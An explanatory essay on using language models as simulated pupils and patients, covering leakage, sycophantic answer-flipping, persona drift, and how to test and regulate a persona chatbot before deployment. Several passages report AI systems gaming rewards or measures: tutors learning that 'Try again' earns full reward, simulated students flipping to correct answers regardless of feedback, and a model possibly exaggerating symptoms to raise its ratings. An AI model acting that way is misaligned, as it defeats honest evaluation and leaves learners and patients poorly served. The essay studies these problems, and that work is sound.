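A trainee teacher who misreads a child's mistake may leave the child more confused, and can't retry the conversation. With a simulated pupil, the trainee can repeat it as often as necessary. Cao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* that simulated pupils who approach a task in different ways can help teachers notice how pupils think.

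Developers also use simulated pupils to train AI tutors. In reinforcement learning, a tutor model tries many replies, and training makes the replies that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward depends on whether the pupil's next answer is better, a pupil must respond to every attempt. Simulation also lets developers try different hints on the same pupil at the same point in a lesson, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of AI tutoring.

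A tutor trained on a simulated pupil may learn habits that work only on that pupil. If the pupil corrects every mistake as soon as it is told that the answer is wrong, a tutor that replies "Try again" earns as much reward as one that works out what the pupil has misunderstood. Training then gives no extra reward for diagnosing mistakes, and a tutor that hasn't learned to do so won't help a child who doesn't know what went wrong. A trainee teacher could pick up the same habit. Few studies would reveal the problem, because only 10 of the 88 that Adak and colleagues analysed in detail measured learning by real people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

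### Three faults in one fractions lesson

Suppose a model plays Leo, an easily distracted ten-year-old who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, so he thinks that 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6. The table shows three points in a lesson where the simulation could go wrong.

| Fault | What the teacher does | Faithful reply | Faulty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence leakage | Asks for 1/3 + 1/6, without commenting on Leo's first answer | 2/9 | 1/2 |
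| Unfaithful misconception | Tells Leo only that 2/6 is wrong | "But 1 and 1 is 2, and 2 and 4 is 6" | "Oh, then it's 3/4" |
| Persona drift | Asks late in the lesson how Leo adds fractions | The wrong method, interrupted by a question about lunch | The wrong method, in calm and orderly sentences |

A simulated misconception is unfaithful if the pupil abandons it without a good reason. A child like Leo who is told that 2/6 is wrong might defend the answer, guess again or get confused, but would be unlikely to discover the right method. The teacher could instead point out that 2/6 is less than 1/2, even though Leo added a quarter to 1/2. If Leo changed his mind after that, the simulation could still be faithful.

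The faults can overlap, since a pupil who jumps to 3/4 also shows knowledge that Leo should lack, but they need different tests. A single reply can reveal competence leakage. Detecting an unfaithful misconception requires comparing the pupil's reactions to different kinds of feedback, and detecting drift requires comparing early and late parts of a conversation.

### Competence leakage in simulated young learners

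*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers or trainee teachers and simulated primary school pupils. GPT-4o played a first-grader adding small numbers. GPT-5.3 played a third-grader doing subtraction and a fifth-grader identifying a mystery powder. A detailed profile listed what each pupil knew and misunderstood. The third-grader, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351 instead of 251.

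Human raters had marked 488 replies that broke the profiles, and Xu and colleagues sorted them by type with the help of four model judges. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses knowledge or a method that the profile rules out. When a teacher asked the simulated pupil Raphael to take 30 apples from 325, he answered 295, although his faulty method gives 315. In metacognition leakage, the pupil recognises a mistake or learns from the conversation when it shouldn't. When a teacher offered Raphael a hint, he explained exactly what was wrong with his method.

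Knowledge leakage accounted for 67% of the violations in subtraction, 55% in the science task and 37% in addition. Metacognition leakage accounted for 8% to 12%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the simulated pupils mostly erred by being too competent. But in the addition task, the two kinds of leakage made up at most 44% of violations, so other faults, such as failing at something the pupil was supposed to know, were more common than leakage. The percentages don't measure how often simulated pupils show leakage, because the researchers selected only conversations that contained a violation.

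They then retested several models on questions that had led to leakage in the subtraction and science tasks, asking each question three times in each of four ways. The table shows how often GPT-5.3 broke the profile again.

| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After the earlier conversation, replayed message by message | 88.3% | 37.3% |
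| After a new version of the conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

A developer who tests a simulated pupil with isolated questions could therefore miss a lot of leakage. Some of the increase may come from the model imitating earlier slips in the replayed conversations. That would fit the lower rates when the model wrote its own replies.

More capable models generally leaked less, but the questions came from GPT-5.3's failures, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Letting GPT-5.5 reason at length slightly reduced leakage on isolated questions and slightly increased it in conversations. Differences this small may not be reliable, because people who checked about 200 of the model judges' verdicts agreed with only 81% of them.

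### Does the pupil change its answer for the right reason?

Raphael's profile lets him follow a teacher's instructions for one problem but requires him to return to his own method on the next. This helps teachers practise finding out how a pupil thinks. To practise explaining, however, they need a simulated pupil who can learn, but only from an explanation that addresses the pupil's mistake.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with seven open models. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer to a maths problem, and then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception about the same kind of maths, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of students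 who switch to the correct answer after each kind, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

Suppose Leo corrects his answer 80% of the time after targeted feedback, 10% after misaligned feedback and 20% after generic feedback. His score is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The table shows results for four of the models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
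| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14, even when the simulated student was prompted to consider whether the feedback fitted their reasoning. A tutor trained on GPT-OSS-120B's student would gain only 3 percentage points by diagnosing the mistake instead of just saying that the answer was wrong. The models that solved the problems best tended to score lowest. Their corrections usually came with a plausible explanation that drew on the teacher's feedback, so to a trainee it would look as if a child were learning.

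The prompts contained the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to infer the misconception. This doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer before receiving feedback, several, especially the stronger ones, gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception but then abandoned it just as readily. Naming the misconception in the prompt might help, but Xu and colleagues' detailed profiles did not prevent leakage.

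### What a faithful pupil would score

A perfect SFS of 1 would mean that the pupil always accepts a well-aimed correction and never finds the right answer otherwise. Few children are like that, because some don't follow a good explanation and others notice their mistake at the slightest hint that something is wrong. If real pupils with Leo's misconception corrected themselves 50% of the time after targeted feedback, 5% after misaligned feedback and 15% after generic feedback, a faithful simulation would score 0.4, and a simulated pupil that scored 0.9 would be too easy to teach.

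The score alone doesn't show how a pupil behaves, because a pupil who always switches to the correct answer and one who never does both score zero. Rates of 90%, 45% and 55% would also give 0.4. Raphael must keep his method whatever the teacher does, so his score should be zero, with all three rates at or near zero.

Do and colleagues did not measure these rates in children. Researchers could measure them by finding pupils who have made the same mistake and randomly assigning the kind of feedback each one receives.

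Without such figures, training could make a simulated pupil unrealistically selective. Do and colleagues first trained two small models on example replies written by GPT-4o mini. This raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.45 and 0.09 respectively.

They then used reinforcement learning, which improved the scores further. The model received a reward of 1 for a correction after targeted feedback and −0.5 for a correction after the other kinds. The signs were reversed when it failed to correct. With equal numbers of each kind of feedback, the average reward is two-thirds of the SFS. Training therefore pushes the model towards a perfect score, which means simulating a pupil who always accepts a good explanation.

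### Measuring persona drift

Researchers measure drift by scoring the same characteristic at several points in a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* that the result can depend on who does the scoring. They had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, play students with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) symptoms. Each simulated student talked to a friend about the school day for nine exchanges. The experiment produced 3,952 conversations, including those from a second scenario about a day at work.

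After every three exchanges, the model completed an ADHD questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questions could not influence later exchanges. Three models that had not seen the persona prompt rated the symptoms visible in the latest three exchanges. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

In the school conversations, the self-ratings of students with high symptoms changed by only 0.1 points, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0. For moderate symptoms, the self-ratings fell by 0.3 and the observers' ratings by 2.8. A developer who checked only the questionnaire would miss the fading behaviour that a trainee teacher would encounter. Haase and colleagues' simulated eating disorder patients also changed little in longer conversations, but that result came from a questionnaire too.

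Self-ratings can also be misleading at the start. In a separate test where the models wrote about a school day, those told only "You are a student" rated themselves 18.2 on average, almost the same as students with moderate ADHD symptoms (18.0), but observers rated them 4.4.

The drift almost disappeared when fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework replaced the friend. For students with high symptoms, the observers' ratings fell by only 0.1 points, a drop 97% smaller than in the free conversations. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this may not mean the script kept the model in character. The free conversations could have moved on to subjects where ADHD is less visible, while the script kept returning to situations where it shows.

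Real students' symptoms also come and go. The study included no conversations with students who have ADHD, so it can't show how much of the four-point fall was unrealistic. Five psychologists agreed closely with the model raters on 20 texts, but they judged how many symptoms a text showed, not whether a real student could have written it. The questionnaire was also designed for adults.

### Do reminders prevent drift?

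*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms. The same four models also rated the visible symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four messages.

Some reminders repeated the whole persona, and others only told the model to remember it. The model received them either at three fixed points or whenever the rating had moved more than about 4 points from its starting value. In another condition, a monitoring model compared the latest rating of each symptom with its starting value and wrote an instruction about what to change. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline once reminders could take effect.

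| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no consistent advantage over a fixed schedule. The conditions that repeated the same text after drift typically used four or five reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Repeating the whole persona worked slightly better than the short reminder.

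Specific instructions worked best by far, but the monitoring model based them on the same symptom ratings used to measure success. A model that is told which symptoms have faded can raise its score by displaying them more, even if the simulated student becomes a caricature. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no real students for comparison.

Each reminder affected only the model's next reply, and the benefit soon wore off. When the persona was repeated at fixed points, the average rating rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those without one, which include the steep fall at the start. With specific instructions, ratings still fell by 7.7 points in total, but most of this was the early fall, and only about 1.6 points came after the instructions could take effect. Giving the instructions earlier might therefore help more than improving their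 wording.

### Comparisons with real pupils

A simulated pupil can stay in character and still be unlike any real child. Researchers have often not checked for this. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review, covering work from 2010 to 2019, which found that almost half of the studies of simulated learners included no formal validation.

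For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed teachers who had tutored simulated students. The teachers complained that the students used overly complex language, showed little emotion, paid unnaturally close attention and were logically inconsistent. The unnatural attention is a particular problem for training, because a teacher who works only with attentive simulated students gets no practice in regaining a child's interest.

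*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared models' test scores with those of real students in both subjects. Without guidance, strong models outscored the average student in every grade. Telling them to answer at a certain grade level changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across subjects and grades. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that, in many models, performance did not rise with the persona's education level as expected.

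*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used real maths tutoring conversations to compare the language, behaviour and knowledge of simulated and real pupils. Prompted models did poorly in automatic and human evaluations. Models trained on real conversations did better, but still fell well short of matching real pupils.

### Training on real pupils' records

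*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to simulate each learner. One learner's records are too few to train a model alone, so the researchers first train a small model on the pooled records of 100 to 200 learners, which teaches it common mistakes. They then train a copy on the individual's records. They compare 60 such copies, across chess, English as a second language and mathematics, with GPT-5.4, which receives each learner's profile in its prompt.

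In the table, fidelity is how well the simulation matches what the learner did, such as the chess move they played, the answer they chose or the kinds of mistakes in their essays. Responsiveness is how often the simulation reaches the right answer after a tutor's guidance. Both run from 0 to 1.

| | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
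| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Fidelity improved greatly in chess, where each learner had about 1,000 training records, but only slightly in mathematics, where each had about 150. The improvement in mathematics was about 26 more matching answers out of 990.

High responsiveness is a doubtful goal when simulating a realistic pupil. In chess and mathematics, a model wrote the guidance, and the target was the best move or the correct answer, not what the learner did next. The measure therefore rewards a simulated pupil that accepts help every time. It also leaves out irrelevant guidance, so a simulation could score 0.9 for responsiveness and still have an SFS of zero, as Do and colleagues' models nearly did.

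Yang and colleagues also used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. Competitive players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of its explanations, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil. They rated its teaching 3.31 on a five-point scale, against 2.99 and 3.08 for the other two. But unlike the GPT-5.4 reward, the StudentSim reward also penalised misdescriptions of the board and checked the teaching style, so the improvement may not be due to a more realistic pupil. Nobody tested whether the tutor made people better at chess.

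A pupil's past work can also go into the prompt. *Who Am I?* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 670 students on a maths website, including 1,775 conversations with human tutors. One model turns a student's latest eight answers and three conversations into a profile of their knowledge, progress, misconceptions, behaviour and writing style. A second model uses the profile to predict the student's next message. The researchers trained the first model to write profiles that made students' real messages more likely, and tested the system on students left out of the training data.

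The simulation made the same kind of move as the real student, such as answering or admitting confusion, 64.4% of the time. The best comparison model, which was trained on the raw history without a profile, managed 60.2%, and the best prompted version of GPT-5.4 managed 49.5%. When the real student made a mistake, the simulation made the same one 14.9% of the time, up from 11.1% for the best alternative. The improvement is statistically significant, but a trainee would still usually meet a different misconception from the real student's, or none at all. (Even the same student might not repeat a mistake, so a perfect match may be impossible.)

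The profiles also showed that knowledge and behaviour are hard to separate. Removing the sections on behaviour and writing style made the simulation slightly worse at predicting mistakes, and removing the sections on knowledge made it slightly worse at predicting behaviour. Therefore, a prompt that specifies only a misconception or only a personality leaves out useful information.

Duan and colleagues tested one message at a time and gave the model the real conversation up to that point, so a bad prediction could not affect the next one. In a full lesson, mistakes could build up and the simulated student could drift from how the real one would behave. The records also contain only each student's reaction to what the tutor actually wrote, so they can't show how that student would have reacted to a better or worse hint.

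## Tests and assurance before deployment

Developers can find many faults in a persona before release by testing the finished product on cases like those expected in use. Two official documents describe much of this testing. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, sets product safety standards for AI in England's schools and colleges. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the paper in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

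The table puts ten steps in order. "Inferred" means that a step follows from the experiments on personas rather than from either document.

| | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the use and who could be harmed | Both documents |
| 2 | Ask whether the product needs a persona | Inferred, though the English standards restrict characters |
| 3 | Set acceptance limits | FDA paper |
| 4 | Compare with the no-persona baseline | Inferred |
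| 5 | Vary wording and irrelevant details | FDA paper for users' wording, inferred for the persona's |
| 6 | Report subgroups and worst cases | Both documents for subgroups, inferred for worst cases |
| 7 | Run long conversations | Both documents |
| 8 | Check judges against qualified people | FDA paper, with details from Innolitics |
| 9 | Pilot under supervision | FDA paper |
| 10 | Retest after every model or prompt change | Both documents |

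Suppose a group of hospitals wants a chatbot on its website that asks adults about their symptoms and recommends emergency care, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. The draft system prompt begins, "You are an experienced triage nurse."

### The use, the harm and the need for a persona

Hospitals should first write down who will use a chatbot, for what, and who should not use it, such as children. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for describing the possible harms. Each card describes one risk, who it could harm and how, and what must happen for that harm to occur. It also includes an example of a prompt and a harmful reply.

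One card for the nurse chatbot might describe a reassuring reply to someone who is having a stroke. The patient is harmed only if they act on the reply without asking anyone else, so the risk is greater for a patient alone at night than for one whose chatbot replies are also read by a human nurse. Similarly, Derczynski and colleagues say that false statements may be a high risk when someone wants political information but a low one in creative writing.

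People outside the development team can point out harms that the team would miss. For *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid addiction or partner violence. They turned the participants' concerns into a list of risks to individuals, care, accountability and the wider supply of information. Each risk comes with questions to help a team decide whether to use a language model.

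The FDA paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating of a reply that tells the patient what to do.

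Next, the hospitals should ask what the nurse line is for. If they want short questions, plain words and clear advice on when to call an ambulance, the prompt can ask for those directly. Expert roles have rarely raised accuracy in well-controlled tests, and this one could lead patients to think a nurse is answering. The hospitals could test the prompt with the nurse line, without it, and with plain instructions in its place. If the plain instructions work as well, the nurse line adds a risk of misleading patients without improving the answers.

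Researchers who simulate people can't easily drop the persona, but they may not need to simulate individuals. Chen and colleagues got closer to the real distribution of opinions by asking models for the probability of each answer.

### Acceptance limits

The FDA paper says companies should specify their methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a chatbot may decide that whatever error rate it finds is good enough.

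In this example, the hospitals require the chatbot to under-triage fewer than 2% of emergencies and send no more than 15% of other patients to emergency care. The nurse line must not lower overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. The hospitals need the second limit because a chatbot could meet the first by sending everyone to hospital, and the FDA paper counts needless referrals as harm too. These figures are invented. Clinicians should set the real ones, and could start from the error rates of the service that the chatbot would replace.

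### How many cases the baseline comparison needs

The FDA paper recommends that companies test the final product as patients will use it. The hospitals also have to run the same cases without the nurse line to find out what it contributes.

Suppose the nurse line really does lower accuracy by 3 points, and that on 10% of cases only one of the two versions is right. Then the chatbot is right only without the line on 6.5% of cases, and right only with it on 3.5%. As in McNemar's test, the other 90% of cases don't help to distinguish the versions. The number of cases needed is

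n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d²

where D is the share of cases on which only one version is right (0.10) and d is the loss in accuracy (0.03). The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it exists. This gives

n = (1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.315)² / 0.0009 ≈ 870

In 870 cases, we would expect the chatbot to get about 57 right only without the nurse line and 30 right only with it.

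The number of cases needed depends heavily on both assumptions. If the versions differed on 20% of cases, the hospitals would need about 1,740 cases. Detecting a 1-point loss with 10% of cases differing would take about 7,800. The hospitals can estimate D, the share of cases on which the versions differ, from a small trial run before choosing the size of the main test. Using the same cases for both versions saves a lot of work, since two separate sets would need about 3,400 cases each if accuracy were around 75%.

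The hospitals should require the whole 95% interval to exclude a loss of 3 points or more, because a non-significant loss could still exceed that limit. With 870 cases, the interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the result. If both versions score the same, the nurse line passes, because the largest loss in the interval is 2.1 points. If the version with the nurse line scores 1 point lower, it fails, because the true loss could be 3.1 points. A nurse line with no effect would pass about 80% of the time.

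### Wording, irrelevant details and subgroups

The FDA paper proposes testing a device with repeated runs, paraphrased questions and information in a different order. Testers should also vary the persona's wording, because small changes to a role have sometimes had large effects. The hospitals could test both "a senior emergency nurse" and "a nurse on a telephone advice line". If the results vary widely, the hospitals should be wary of relying on the version that happened to score best, and should test it again on new cases.

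They should also change details that ought not to matter, such as the patient's name, while keeping the symptoms the same. But the advice may correctly change with the patient's age, because the same symptom can be more dangerous in an older person.

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. If 44 of the 870 test cases come from patients who write little English, a 20-point fall in accuracy for them lowers overall accuracy by only 1 point. The FDA paper lists demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy as possible subgroups, and the Department for Education expects testing with "a diverse and realistic range" of users. A useful report gives the number of cases in each group beside its result, because the worst of 20 small groups will often look bad by chance. It should also include the worst conversations in full, since a clinician may recognise a dangerous pattern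 from just one.

### Long conversations and rare failures

A patient might begin with a headache, mention a numb arm ten messages later and then insist that it's nothing. The FDA paper proposes measuring how long a device takes to recommend urgent care as a situation develops, and whether a user can pressure it into giving false reassurance. It also counts excessive refusals as failures. Under the English standards, filters for harmful content should work throughout a conversation.

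Hospitals should also have observers rate a persona's transcripts for drift, because the model's self-ratings can miss it. When models played students with ADHD, their self-ratings barely changed while their visible symptoms faded. Drift is harmful if a nurse persona stops asking about warning signs, though it might be harmless if the persona only becomes chatty after 20 messages.

Simulated patients make such tests possible without putting anyone at risk. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, MIT researchers described using simulated personas to test mental health chatbots on rare and extreme cases, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). But simulated patients often resemble one another too closely, so the test set should also include conversations based on real cases.

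Now suppose the chatbot gets through 300 emergency conversations without missing one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent conversations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a chatbot handles about 300 simulated emergency conversations without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, if 20,000 people with emergencies used the chatbot in a year, up to 200 of them could get the wrong advice. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

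The conversations also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the hospitals wrote only 30 cases and ran each ten times, and each case always produced the same result, they would have only 30 independent tests. The upper bound would then be about 9.5%.

### Who checks the answers

Reading hundreds of conversations takes clinicians a long time, so developers often have another model do it. Under the FDA paper, the people who judge a device's answers should be independent of both the company selling it and the developer of the underlying model, and so should model judges. Innolitics, which has promoted model judges since 2024, gives the example of a company with 10,000 reports to check. People could mark 1,000 of them, and a model trained on their decisions could mark the rest.

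That saves money, but only if the judge catches the errors that matter. If it noticed only half of the missed emergencies, 300 conversations with no detected failures would put the upper bound on the rate of missed emergencies at about 2% instead of 1%. Experts should therefore check a random sample of the conversations the judge passed, as well as those it marked as failures, without knowing which version of the prompt produced each one. Emergency clinicians should do this for triage, and teachers for a tutor. They may still disagree, as experts did about clinical reasoning in Abdullahi and colleagues' study, so the report should give their level of agreement.

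### Supervised pilots

The FDA paper describes five ways to confirm test results in clinical conditions, in order of rigour. A company can run the device on past patients' records, or run it alongside normal care without letting its output affect anyone (shadow deployment). It can hire actors to play patients, have clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases, or conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. The paper does not call for a prospective study of every device.

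The hospitals might choose shadow deployment, in which patients' messages go to both the chatbot and a human nurse, but only the nurse's reply reaches the patient. If that went well, the chatbot could draft replies for a nurse to approve. A nurse who has read hundreds of good drafts may stop noticing bad ones, so the hospitals could occasionally insert a draft with a deliberate error and measure how often nurses catch it. A low catch rate would mean that the nurses' supervision protects patients less than it seems to.

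### Retesting after changes

Test results apply only to the model and prompt that produced them. Bisbee and colleagues found that an OpenAI update changed the ratings their survey personas gave, with no change to the prompt. The Department for Education expects suppliers to test new versions or models before release. The FDA paper suggests retesting a modified device on the same abilities, and asks how companies should handle changes that the model's developer makes without their involvement.

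A company can reduce this problem by paying for access to a fixed version of a model and requiring notice before it changes. Innolitics also proposes running a test set every night. A nightly set of 100 cases would reveal a large drop in performance but not a small one, because if 10% of answers differed from the original run, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Developers still need to run the full test after any known change, including a small edit to the persona. They should also replace some of the cases over time, or they may end up tuning the prompt to those particular cases.

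Some critics doubt that retesting can keep up with changes to these systems. At the FDA meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the research group NCHR argued that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible, especially with the agency's limited resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies to study drift before approval rather than after patients had started using the product. Both objections are strongest for products whose developers can't keep the model version from changing.

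### An assurance case for the nurse chatbot

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is acceptable for one stated use. Safety engineers have long written similar documents for nuclear plants and railways. A good assurance case also lists the findings that would prove it wrong.

The hospitals could claim that, for adults describing new symptoms in English on their website, the chatbot meets both triage limits, and that the nurse line lowers accuracy by no more than 3 points. They would specify the exact prompt and model version in the claim.

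The argument is the reasoning that connects the tests to that claim. The test cases have to resemble the cases of the website's patients. Independent clinicians must have decided the correct urgency for each case without seeing the chatbot's answer. The results have to hold in long conversations and in each important subgroup, and the hospitals must not have changed the product since the tests. If any of these conditions fails, good test scores don't establish the claim.

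Suppose the hospitals run 900 conversations, of which 300 are emergencies. The chatbot misses one emergency, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.6%, within the 2% limit. Two misses would raise the bound to 2.1%, and the chatbot would fail. It sends 72 of the other 600 patients (12%) to emergency care, with an upper bound of about 14%. On the same 900 cases, the version with the nurse line is 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

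Then, during shadow deployment, a nurse notices that older patients sometimes describe a stroke as "a funny turn". The hospitals find 50 such conversations, and in four of them the chatbot recommended rest at home. That 8% miss rate defeats the claim, because the argument depended on the results holding in each important subgroup. The hospitals can fix the chatbot and test it again, or narrow the claim by sending all older patients straight to a human nurse.

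The format doesn't guarantee honesty, since a company that writes its own case can choose favourable evidence, so someone independent should try to refute it. A good product can also fail a strict limit by bad luck. A chatbot that actually missed 1% of emergencies would have only about a 20% chance of missing at most one in a test of 300, so the hospitals would have good reason to test more cases.

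A tutor and a survey simulation need different evidence, because the tutor has to help a pupil and the simulation has to resemble real people.

| | Tutor | Survey simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the baseline | The persona improves teaching without making explanations less accurate | The persona brings answers closer to those of real people |
| Subgroups | The same work gets the same mark, whoever the pupil is | Averages, variety and links between answers match each group's |
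| Long conversations | Explanations stay correct and the tutor keeps giving hints | A respondent's answers stay as consistent as a real person's |
| Human check | Teachers review the feedback, and pupils take a later test without the tutor | A random sample of people answers the same questions |
| Finding that would defeat the case | Pupils learn less than with the no-persona tutor | Real answers lead to a different conclusion |

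### What official rules require

England's school standards restrict personas directly, whereas the EU and US rules described here mostly regulate the finished product and its use.

The Department for Education expects products for pupils to avoid names, avatars or characters that suggest a person, and to avoid phrases such as "I think". It makes an exception for role play that has a teaching purpose, a time limit and a clear frame, such as language practice. A permanent tutor with a human name would probably not qualify. A conversation with a historical figure might, but the department also objects to misleading the user and to "unjustified confidence". In a speech, the education secretary argued that AI which mimics human social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children.

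These restrictions apply to products for learners, so they do not seem to cover a simulated pupil for trainee teachers. The standards are guidance, but schools can use them to choose products, and some of the standards refer to existing law.

The EU's AI Act lists several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including systems that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned. An essay-grading system would therefore usually count as high-risk, while a chatbot that only answers pupils' questions might not. The Act also lists systems for the emergency triage of patients. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and achieve a suitable level of accuracy. Neither the education nor the triage entry mentions personas.

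These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems on the high-risk list. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. A triage chatbot could be both a listed use and a medical device, so its developer would have to work out which date applies. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

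In the US, software is, with some exceptions, a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. One exception covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must let the professional check the reasons for its advice. A chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify for this exception. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, confirms that existing policies apply to device software for patients.

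Software for doctors can also count as a device when doctors have little time to check its advice. In their presentation on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of an algorithm that recommends whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. A product that used an emergency physician persona for the same purpose would probably be a device too, because the purpose of a product matters more to the FDA than the wording of its persona.

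The FDA's discussion paper adds no requirements. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, and notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

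The FDA has not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on a mental health app's website, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) discusses "AI therapists" and chatbots that resemble healthcare providers, but most mental health apps are sold as wellness products that the agency does not review. A company could therefore release a supportive, counsellor-like chatbot without showing the FDA any evidence, as long as it didn't intend the chatbot to treat an illness. At the committee's November 2025 meeting, the researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong warned that many general-purpose chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

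The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Organisations that follow it describe the context in which they will use a system, measure the risks and manage them. These steps fit most of the test plan. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including people's tendency to treat AI as human or rely on it too much, but it does not list personas.

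For survey research, the main international code comes from ESOMAR, an association of market researchers, and the International Chamber of Commerce. Its 2025 revision calls for openness about the use of AI and synthetic data, so a company should not present simulated respondents as real people. The code gives no minimum figure for the accuracy of simulations, so a researcher could follow it by disclosing the method and still publish a wrong result.

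### Is this too much for one line?

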